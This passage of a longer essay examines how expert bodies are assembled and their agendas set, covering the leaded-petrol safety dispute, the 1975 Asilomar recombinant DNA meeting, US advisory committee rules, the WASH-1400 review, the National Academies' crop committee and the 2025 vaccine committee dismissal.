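In an account written 27 years after the paper, Patterson told Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. He said that he afterwards lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed.

### Was there a safe threshold?

In June 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution heard both men, a week apart. Kehoe put the threshold for poisoning in young children at 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or about 80 micrograms per decilitre. This was the level at which doctors had begun to recognise illness, so damage too slight to diagnose would not have affected the figure.

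Patterson argued that the body's response to lead increases continuously with dose, and that recognised poisoning is only the extreme of that response. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, also told the senators that lower exposures might harm children and pregnant women. Muskie asked Kehoe whether medical opinion agreed that there was no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as he was, but added, "I have more experience in this field than anyone else alive."

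Needleman and his colleagues tested the threshold in 1979 by measuring lead in baby teeth shed by schoolchildren near Boston. They compared 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. The researchers checked 39 other possible differences between the children's families, but a comparison like this cannot rule out every difference. Later, better studies found effects at still lower levels.

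Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8 per cent of American children aged six months to five years had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The average fell from 15 in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s, as refiners removed lead from petrol and manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans. Researchers have not identified a safe level. The US reference value, which now prompts action for an individual child, is 3.5, and Kehoe's threshold was 23 times as high.

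### Who had to prove harm?

The third premise made the other two hard to challenge. Critics needed data to show harm, but the companies were paying for nearly all the research, and the laboratory they paid looked mainly for illness that a doctor could recognise. Kehoe could cite the resulting lack of evidence as a reason to keep leaded petrol on sale. Nriagu points out that this arrangement suited Ethyl whether or not the product was safe. If leaded petrol was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proving so would take many years. A group that produces the only data can therefore also set the burden of proof without falsifying anything.

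At the 1966 hearings, Kehoe testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war despite the growth in traffic. Patterson was able to challenge this with figures from a separate air-sampling network, which showed lead rising in the same city. Kehoe's early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which could alone explain the decline he reported.

Kehoe also applied a different standard to alternatives to lead. Muskie asked him whether a non-toxic substitute, if one existed, would be better for health. Kehoe resisted, saying that "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment" (U.S. Senate, *Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution*, 1966). Hamilton and Henderson had asked for similar caution about lead in 1925.

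The industry's scientists remained influential after Patterson's challenge. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to assess airborne lead. Staff found candidates for the panel by asking people they knew and trusted. Needleman writes that no member or consultant had worked on airborne lead, but he also lists as a consultant T. J. Chow, who had studied airborne lead deposited in Greenland ice. The staff passed over Patterson and two other scientists who were worried about low doses, and one staff member told a reporter that the other two might disrupt the committee's work. The consultants included Kehoe, one of his colleagues, three DuPont employees and one Ethyl employee. One of the DuPont scientists, who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless, drafted the sections on lead additives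 and on adult health.

The Academy defended its selection by saying that it chose people for their competence, wherever they worked. That is a reasonable defence of choosing any one consultant, but it does not explain why the Academy left equally competent critics off the panel. The panel's 1971 report found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to lead in blood, and the industry presented this as showing that leaded petrol was safe. For its next report on lead, in 1980, the Academy put Patterson on the committee and printed his dissent as a chapter.

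The EPA changed the burden of proof before the science was complete. In February 1972 it proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds, reasoning that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would support the proposal in public. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's right to act on a significant risk. Apart from the health concerns, lead was also being phased out because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to new cars.

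### The case for Kehoe

Kehoe's work on factory safety was valuable. After the early deaths, he helped introduce precautions in the plants, and he reported that gas masks had reduced illness among the men. He developed the use of safe exposure limits in lead factories, and the American Industrial Hygiene Association elected him president. In 1966 he was still telling senators that lead poisoning in industry was a serious and preventable problem. His methods worked well in factories, where doses were high and the victims were adults with visible symptoms. They were much less suited to children who absorbed small amounts every day.

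His demand for facts was also defensible in 1925. The critics had few data, and the president of the American Public Health Association agreed that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. The difficulty with Aub's rule was that nobody can prove a substance has no ill effects at all. The 1926 committee proposed a way around both problems. Companies could sell leaded petrol, but the government would keep studying the people who breathed it and change the rules if they became ill. That would have given the public a second source of data about 40 years before Patterson provided one.

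## How the organisers of Asilomar chose the participants and the question

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique some of them had helped to invent, although nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous. The makers of leaded petrol, by contrast, kept selling it for decades while they waited for critics to prove harm. The biologists also decided who would meet to discuss the danger, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, and which kinds of danger the meeting would consider.

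Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Bacteria make restriction enzymes, which cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA with the same kind of cut. A scientist can use it to open a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), insert a gene from a frog or a virus, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains of this species live in the human gut, so some biologists feared that an escaped bacterium might spread a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a tumour-causing virus.

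Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned such an experiment in 1971 with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the work after consulting other colleagues.

### From a half-hour discussion to a guest list

Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed how this worry led to an international meeting. He was himself involved in the events, because from 1975 to 1981 he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that turned the meeting's conclusions into rules.

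In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described the technique at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of closed meetings where researchers discuss their latest work. Another participant remarked that they could now put together any DNA they wanted. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that people wanted to discuss both the hazards and the social implications. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, could find only half an hour for this on the last morning, when many participants had already left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. Their letter, written before any experts had been chosen, warned of hazards to laboratory workers and the public but left out the social implications.

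The Academy asked Singer who should lead the study. She suggested Berg, who picked the other committee members: David Baltimore, James Watson, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed the technique with Boyer, reportedly asked to join, but Berg told him the committee would consist of cancer researchers. When Cohen learned it had met without any plasmid specialists, he threatened to write a letter of his own. Berg then invited him, Boyer and two others to sign the committee's report.

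The seven men met for one day in April 1974. The Academy made them an official committee only in late May, because its president did not want their report to look like a private letter. In July they asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists". Researchers in the United States and abroad observed the moratorium.

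Berg chaired the organising committee for the meeting as well. The organisers chose the heads of three working groups, who mostly recruited people they knew. Richard Novick, for example, brought in the members of a task force on naming plasmids that he already belonged to. Berg asked the organisers and group heads for suggestions, drew up a list of about 150 scientists, sent it back to them for comment, and then decided the final list himself. About 90 of the guests were American, and another 60 came from 12 other countries. Peterson counted 133 molecular biologists, four lawyers and 16 journalists among the 153 people who came. The journalists had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

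This list had a fair balance of views on laboratory safety. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted to end it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, had complained in *Nature* that Berg's group could have written "less pompously", while Roy Curtiss of Alabama wanted tighter restrictions in some respects. The disciplines were less balanced. Few guests had dealt with epidemics, and Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the lack of "ecologists with a global point of view". Interests were hardly balanced at all, since nearly everyone worked in the field that the rules would restrict. The organisers invited scientists from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle because industry would grow engineered bacteria in the largest quantities, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or the people who lived near laboratories.

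The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He could not come and suggested a younger member instead. The organisers turned this person down because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King, a critic at MIT, but King said they had not.

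### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the meeting by reminding participants that they were there to discuss the hazards of the research, not whether to do it at all or how to keep it from producing weapons.

Although the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with weapons, the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme that involved members of its Asilomar delegation, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) argues that the discussion of the threat would have been better if Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had attended. However, he could hardly have exposed the secret Soviet programme.

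Another omission concerned money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on the technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech the following year.

The organisers also set aside the genetic engineering of human beings, which had been central to public debate at the start of the decade, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg with questions about it and reminded him that Watson and others had urged the public to start discussing its moral, legal and political implications.

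There was a practical case for such a narrow agenda. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. The participants only just managed to agree on laboratory rules in three and a half days, so they could not have settled the future of human heredity as well. But lack of time does not explain the silence about the patent, which would have taken a minute to announce and bore directly on how far outsiders should trust the advice.

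### The meeting

On the second day Novick's group proposed sorting experiments into six classes of hazard and banning those in the highest class. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms "capable of causing epidemic disease", and they admitted that all of them probably had too little experience. He thought that people who knew little about disease were worrying about hazards that might not exist, and he later called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". Zinder later described a similar lack of experience across the whole field, whose early researchers had mostly trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual precautions against infection.

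Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, dissented in the opposite direction. He had earlier refused to share some hybrid viruses with laboratories unless they agreed to take precautions, and several researchers who agreed then broke their word. At Asilomar, most of the working group on animal viruses thought that existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk would usually be enough. Lewis alone wrote a minority report, which argued that experiments with animal viruses should wait until someone had developed safer carriers for the DNA.

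Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, one of the organisers, was meanwhile promoting "biological containment", the use of plasmids, viruses and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, to keep people safe even if a technician made a mistake. A day later the virus group issued a new report, with eight signatures and no dissent, that supported both biological and physical containment. Brenner may have done as much as Lewis to change the group's mind, but the group had at least let Lewis put his objection in writing next to the majority's view.

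On the third morning, participants received an open letter questioning the meeting's agenda from nine members of Science for the People, including Beckwith and King. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the technique wisely by themselves. The participants never formally discussed the letter and spent the morning on scientific presentations.

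That evening a panel of lawyers raised a similar objection, and this time the scientists listened. Alexander Capron, a law professor, wanted to persuade the scientists to share the decision. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes him telling them, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." His colleague Roger Dworkin explained how victims of an accident could sue, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

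The organisers spent the night writing a statement and presented it on the last morning, with a noon deadline. Berg preferred to reach agreement informally, but Brenner forced votes on particular points. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and two Nobel laureates, Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

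The vote for the statement exaggerates how far the participants agreed. Anderson, one of the meeting's harshest critics, told Fredrickson that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The statement ended the moratorium for most experiments, divided them into four levels of risk with matching precautions, and advised against carrying out the most dangerous experiments. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

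### Were the rules too strict?

The NIH committee's first full draft of the rules, in mid-1975, was looser than the Asilomar statement. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) points out that most of the committee's members already used the technique or planned to. But Berg and other Asilomar participants objected to the draft, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The NIH tightened the rules before issuing them in June 1976. The leading scientists' caution was therefore not just a show for journalists.

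Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. Much of the argument for this had been available at Asilomar. Anderson and another British scientist had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Novick's group had considered similar calculations in its report. But the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb this work. If more people with Anderson's experience had attended, the estimate of the risk might have come down two years earlier.

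In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a sequel to his 1974 letter. The draft reported that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". On its own this was weak evidence against a rare disaster, because the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent per study, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The containment rules might also have prevented accidents. The biology of *E. coli* K-12 was a better reason to relax the rules. The NIH relaxed them at the end of 1978, especially for experiments with *E. coli*, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

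Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. He insisted that nobody should use this to judge the decision, because the participants could not have known it. That is fair in judging whether they acted sensibly, but the later record helps to show that they overestimated the laboratory risk.

The mistake seems to have done fairly little harm. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated that it delayed research by two or three years at most. He thought the strictness of the first rules mattered less than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. The rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have measured the risk. However, *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate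 there. Brenner had warned before the meeting that accidents in this field are "self-replicating and could also be contagious". Some excess caution was reasonable in 1975, because a laboratory may not be able to recall an organism that has spread, whereas it can make up for a lost year.

The scientists at Asilomar made the rules too strict even though they wanted to do the experiments. Inexperience with infection is one explanation, but they also had an interest in looking careful. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that they had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) reports that in 1974 Baltimore described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Many participants were willing to accept strict rules of their own making in order to stay in charge.

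### The argument over who set the question

The historian Susan Wright, who helped to start the public dispute over the research at the University of Michigan, argues that this control was Asilomar's main legacy. The meeting treated the issues as technical and gave biomedical researchers the central role in decisions, which suited leading scientists and industry. She does not accept that the NIH relaxed its rules simply because the facts had become clear, since much was still uncertain and commercial pressure was growing. She compares the United States with Britain, where the equivalent advisory group included trade-union representatives of laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, until worries about international competition brought the two back together. Her comparison suggests that a wider membership can affect decisions, but not for long when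 economic pressure is strong.

Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the governance of biology, makes a similar criticism about how scientists approach genome editing. He objects that those who follow Asilomar's example decide which problems a technology raises before they invite the public to deliberate. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy, argues that the meeting encouraged scientists to treat physical risk as the main concern. She says this left them unprepared for later disputes in poorer countries over patents, farmers and genetically modified crops (*Science* editorial, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). Some of those countries imposed moratoria or bans. It is hard to know whether a broader meeting in 1975 would have foreseen these disputes, but someone who worked with farmers would have been more likely to raise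 them than a specialist in bacterial viruses.

Berg defended the meeting but admitted mistakes. "We bungled things," he recalled, "but we built some sort of edifice." During the political fight of 1977, he had said that speaking out was right at the time, but declined to say whether he would do it again. Fredrickson also admired what the scientists had achieved, but he insisted that the NIH consult the public before issuing its rules. Some scientists strongly opposed this. The agency invited groups such as Friends of the Earth and the League of Women Voters to its meetings.

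Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on a citizens' board that reviewed the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate specialists in infectious disease and immunology, issued an open call for papers, and approached environmental and occupational health groups. He admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. An open call did carry that risk, but nominations of infectious disease specialists carried much less. The organisers could have invited more people qualified to answer the question while keeping it just as narrow.

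### Fifty years later

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos of Rice University, the bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford and the Science History Institute gathered about 300 people at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the organisers deliberately drew on a wider range of people than in 1975. They invited social scientists, regulators, artists and members of Indigenous groups, along with 60 younger "next-generation leaders". They also included participants from China and the Global South, who had been absent the first time.

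Critics doubted that this had changed the balance much. Stevens and Newman, who campaign on biotechnology, wrote beforehand that the organisers had invited some critics but refused at least one, a practising scientist. Naomi Kosmehl, who works for Save Our Seeds, a group critical of genetic engineering, attended on a grant as one of the younger leaders. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025), she wrote that most participants worked in biotechnology, that many of those born abroad had trained and worked in the United States, and that those from the Global South had no part in organising the working groups. The organisers did admit opponents such as her, but she found few people there who asked why the public distrusted the industry.

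The agenda was wider too, with five themes that included biological weapons and artificial intelligence, but human genetic engineering was still missing. The organisers had specifically raised experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and had admitted critics of gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. But Cobb, who took part, reports that participants said little about either subject.

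The meeting covered so many subjects that it did not try to reach a single conclusion. Participants drafted "entreaties", or earnest requests for others to consider something, and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. This threshold protected minority views much better than a show of hands, but it meant an entreaty could pass with the support of only 30 people out of 300.

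Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the 1975 statement had more force because its supporters bound themselves to limits, which the NIH could then turn into rules. Nobody who signed an entreaty in 2025 promised to do anything. The wording matters, but so does who paid for the research. In the 1970s most of the money was federal, and scientists who broke the NIH's rules risked losing their grants. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that very few people did such work in 1975, which made it possible to keep it "under control". The tools are now cheap and widespread, so even a promise from everyone at the 2025 meeting would have covered only a small share of the people able to use them.

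## How advisory committees are filled

Paul Berg could choose the Asilomar guests himself because no law governed whom he invited. Committees that advise the US government have had to follow written rules since Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. Many citizens and members of Congress believed such committees duplicated one another's work and lacked oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some also thought that committees meeting behind closed doors failed to represent the public.

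The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (text from the General Services Administration, 2013) calls for a "fairly balanced" membership and for safeguards to stop the appointing authority or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the advice. Committees that Congress creates must meet both requirements. The National Academies point out that committees created by the president or an agency must meet them only "to the extent they are applicable", and the Act does not define that extent. Under the General Services Administration's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011), an agency must write a plan for balancing each committee it sets up at its own discretion.

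Agencies check for financial conflicts of interest among experts they appoint as temporary government employees, but not among "representatives", who speak for a group such as farmers or manufacturers. In 2004 the GAO found that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives of their fields of expertise, so these experts avoided the check.

### From the task to the final list

The National Academies publish their procedure for appointing committees, so an outsider can follow it from start to finish. It begins with the wording of the task, which determines the kinds of expert the committee needs. For example, a committee needs toxicologists to judge whether an engineered maize is safe to eat, and economists to judge who profits from it. For a study of engineered crops that began in 2014, the Academies negotiated the task with the sponsors, who included the US Department of Agriculture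 and three foundations. The sponsors could nominate members but not choose them, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016).

The next step is to collect names. The crop study received several hundred nominations, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approved the members. The search was wider than the one for the 1971 lead panel, whose staff had asked people they knew.

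Candidates then declare their ties. The National Academies' current policy normally rules out anyone who owns shares worth $15,000 or more in a company that the committee's work could directly affect. It also normally rules out anyone who currently does paid consulting for such a company, however small the fee, or who serves on its board or as its expert witness, even unpaid. A research grant from the company does not count if the company awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

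The Academies must disclose a member's relevant business ties from the previous five years, any published positions on the central issues, and any work for organisations that have taken a public stand, but these past ties and opinions do not disqualify anyone. An employee of a seed company normally cannot join a committee on engineered crops, but an employee of a group that campaigns against those crops can, if open to persuasion. Opposing opinions can balance each other, but it would be odd to balance a seed company's employee with one from a pesticide company. Companies may still think this difference in treatment is unfair.

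Finally, the Academies judge the balance of the whole group. They announce a provisional committee and give the public 20 days to comment on it, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. In the crop study, the provisional members also discussed their conflicts of interest, points of view and any missing expertise at their first meeting.

### How often chance leaves dissenters out

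A committee may have no dissenters even if nobody tried to exclude them. If a share *d* of the specialists in a large field dissent, and a panel of *n* is chosen from them at random, the probability that it has no dissenters is (1 − *d*)^*n*. For a panel of ten, this is about 11 per cent if a fifth of the field dissents, and about 60 per cent if one specialist in twenty does.

| Share of the field that dissents | No dissenter on a panel of 7 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 20 |
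|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 21% | 11% | 1% |
| 5 per cent | 70% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 per cent | 93% | 90% | 82% |

People do not choose committee members at random. If a fifth of the experts in a field dissent, a randomly chosen panel of ten has an 11 per cent chance of including no dissenter. That chance rises to 31 per cent if the people choosing are half as likely to pick any given dissenter as any other expert.

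One panel without a dissenter is weak evidence of bias, but a series of them can be strong evidence. If a fifth of the field dissents, the chance that five randomly chosen panels of ten would all lack a dissenter is only about 1 in 70,000. If one specialist in twenty dissents, the chance is about 8 per cent. Critics therefore need to know roughly how common dissent is before they accuse anyone of excluding it.

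Chance often leaves a small minority off a committee, so those who appoint it sometimes need to add a dissenter deliberately. They should do so when the dissenter has contributory expertise and an argument the other members would have to answer, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. The case is stronger where one employer or funder supports most of the field, since dissenters may be rare only because they left the field or never found a job in it. The case is weak where specialists have already tested the dissenting claim and found it false. The committee can then invite the dissenter to testify, or answer the argument in writing, without giving the dissenter a seat.

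If one of a committee's ten seats goes to a dissenter whose view is shared by one specialist in twenty, that view has twice its proportional share of the seats. This does little harm if the committee has to explain its reasoning, but the dissenter's vote could decide the result if the committee settles questions by close votes.

### A critic and a defender on one panel

In 1977, after pressure from a congressman, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deliberately put a critic on its advisory committee on WASH-1400, the old Atomic Energy Commission's study of accident risk, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used *event trees*, which trace what could follow a mishap such as a burst pipe as each safety system works or fails, and *fault trees*, which trace a system's failure back to the parts and human errors that could cause it. By combining the probabilities along the branches,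 the team estimated how often a reactor's core would melt and how many people would die. Nobody had done this for a whole reactor before. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an official at the old Commission, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

When the final version came out in October 1975, the Commission announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics objected to the calculations and to how the team had handled comments on its draft. Congressman Morris Udall held hearings, and in March 1977 he asked the Commission for a new summary written by a group that included critics. The Commission refused to replace the summary but agreed to a review.

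*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes how the Commission chose the seven people who reviewed WASH-1400. Saul Levine, the Commission's head of research, approached the physicist Harold Lewis about chairing the group. They then redrafted its charter and drew up a list of members that included critics of the study, people who had praised it, and people who had taken no position. Levine had been central to preparing WASH-1400, so he was helping to choose the people who would judge his own work. The result suggests that he did not pick a friendly panel, but a less scrupulous official could have done so.

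Frank von Hippel of Princeton had published widely read criticism of the study. Herbert Kouts, on the other side, had run the government's research on reactor safety while Rasmussen's team was at work. The group also included Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Walter Loewenstein of the electricity industry's research institute, William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. The group had a good balance of views but a poorer balance of disciplines, because none of the seven held a post in statistics or earthquake science, both subjects on which it ended up criticising the study.

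In May 1978, before the group had finished, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on and told the Commission's chairman that he had never intended each member to "stand squarely in the middle", only for the group as a whole to be balanced. He also said that several members had prior views more open to criticism than Budnitz's new job. This is a reasonable defence of appointing people with opinions, but it applies less well to Budnitz, who started the job in August and attended the last meetings as a senior employee of the agency that had commissioned the review. The Academies' present rules would probably have excluded him, because they bar a sponsor's employees who have a part in related policy.

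The reviewers agreed on nearly everything. They judged the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. To estimate how often a reactor would fail to shut down, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of upper and lower bounds that were a million times apart, which gave a figure 1,000 times the lower bound. The reviewers called the practice "most deplorable" because the lower bound was irrelevant to the problem. They also found that the executive summary, the part most people read, did not describe the study's contents properly and understated both the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident.

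The group also rejected an accusation by the Union of Concerned Scientists that the study's team had been dishonest in leaving out a section on quality control, the checks meant to catch faulty parts and workmanship. The reviewers called the accusation "without merit", though they understood why the omission had made sceptics suspicious. Von Hippel's name on the verdict made it more convincing than it would have been from a panel of the study's supporters.

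Von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues on one point in a footnote to the report. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could show.

In January 1979 the Commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the agency's response. The Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it did not withdraw the study itself and supported wider use of the method. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received WASH-1400. Whenever staff used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks, they also had to mention how hard it was to be confident in estimates far lower than experience could confirm. This requirement came within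 five months of von Hippel's footnote, which had made the same point.

The reviewers had also complained that the Commission was neglecting one of the study's most useful findings, that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Undeclared ties on the crop committee

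The Academies' crop committee sought different opinions, hearing 80 invited presentations and reading more than 700 comments and documents from the public. Outsiders also influenced its membership. After public criticism of the provisional list and two resignations, the Academies added a molecular biologist and two sociologists with international experience, bringing the committee to 20 members. Its May 2016 report stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members".

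Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Tim Schwab, who worked for the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, checked this statement against public records. In *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), they looked for six kinds of tie to engineered crops or to companies with a stake in them: patents, shares, advisory posts, research funding, employment and consulting. They counted ties from the study period or the three years before it.

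By these criteria, six of the 20 members had conflicts. Five had received research funding from companies and five had patents or patent applications; four had both. Krimsky and Schwab found no member with a financial tie to a company that would gain from restricting the crops. The conflicts also mattered legally, because since 1997 the Act has barred federal agencies from using an Academies committee's advice unless the Academies disclose any conflict and judge it unavoidable.

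The Academies' own rules were narrower: they covered only current interests and excluded investments below $10,000. Krimsky and Schwab argued that five of the six members would probably have had a conflict under those rules too. The exception was Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist who had acknowledged company funding in a 2012 article.

In a brief statement, the National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with the Academies' policy and called it "unfair and disingenuous" for the critics to apply their own idea of a conflict of interest. The Academies did not dispute any of the patents or grants or explain why these fell outside the policy. Krimsky and Schwab could not settle this either, because the Academies keep members' declarations confidential.

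Krimsky and Schwab's evidence has some weaknesses. Most of the patents they listed belonged to universities or research foundations, so the inventors' gain would depend on royalties, for which Krimsky and Schwab gave no figures. They also wrote that the six members supplied all of the committee's expertise in several fields, including food science. But the committee's published biographies show that one of the other 14, Bruce Hamaker, was a professor of food science at Purdue University. However, Krimsky and Schwab may have missed some conflicts, because they could not see members' private investments or most of their grants.

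Krimsky and Schwab did not test the committee's conclusions, including the best known, that there was no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Two supporters of the technology, L. Val Giddings and Henry Miller, also attacked the report. In *Elevating the conversation about GE crops*, the committee replied that they had misrepresented the report, and pointed out that there was less evidence that herbicide-resistance traits raised yields. A committee that simply served the seed companies would be unlikely to stress this. The undeclared ties are therefore a good reason to criticise the Academies' disclosure, but they are not evidence that the crops are unsafe.

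Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that in May 2017 the Academies began printing conflict disclosures in the reports themselves and said they were reconsidering their treatment of past ties and their financial thresholds. The committee denied in a letter to a newspaper that conflicts had tainted its work. Four years later, the watchdog POGO (2021) sent the Academies 11 recommendations for stronger rules. The current policy requires disclosure of five years of past ties, more than the three years Krimsky and Schwab had requested. They had also wanted the Academies to abolish the threshold for investments, but the Academies have raised it to $15,000.

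### The vaccine committee and the courts

The Academies depend on their reputation, so criticism can push them to change. A government minister may care less, and opponents then have to rely on the courts to enforce the Act. Walters explains in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that judges have usually been reluctant to do so. They have either refused to rule on balance or deferred heavily to the agency, because they could find no clear standard in the text. In one case, consumer groups complained that a federal committee on food safety had no consumer representatives. Edwards recounted in a partial dissent in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* that the trial judge dismissed the case because the groups had no specific evidence that the committee failed to represent their views. The appeals court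 upheld the dismissal in 1989.

The rule faced a much harder test on 9 June 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how doctors should use vaccines. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines before taking office. He appointed new members and excluded outside medical organisations from the committee's working groups, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). Medical societies sued.

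Judge Brian Murphy first had to consider whether the Act covered the committee. In February 2026, he asked both sides in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al.* (Murphy, 2026) to address a Supreme Court remark about a similar health panel. The Court had said that the panel stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. If this reasoning applies widely, a committee could become exempt from the balance rule just as its decisions become more powerful.

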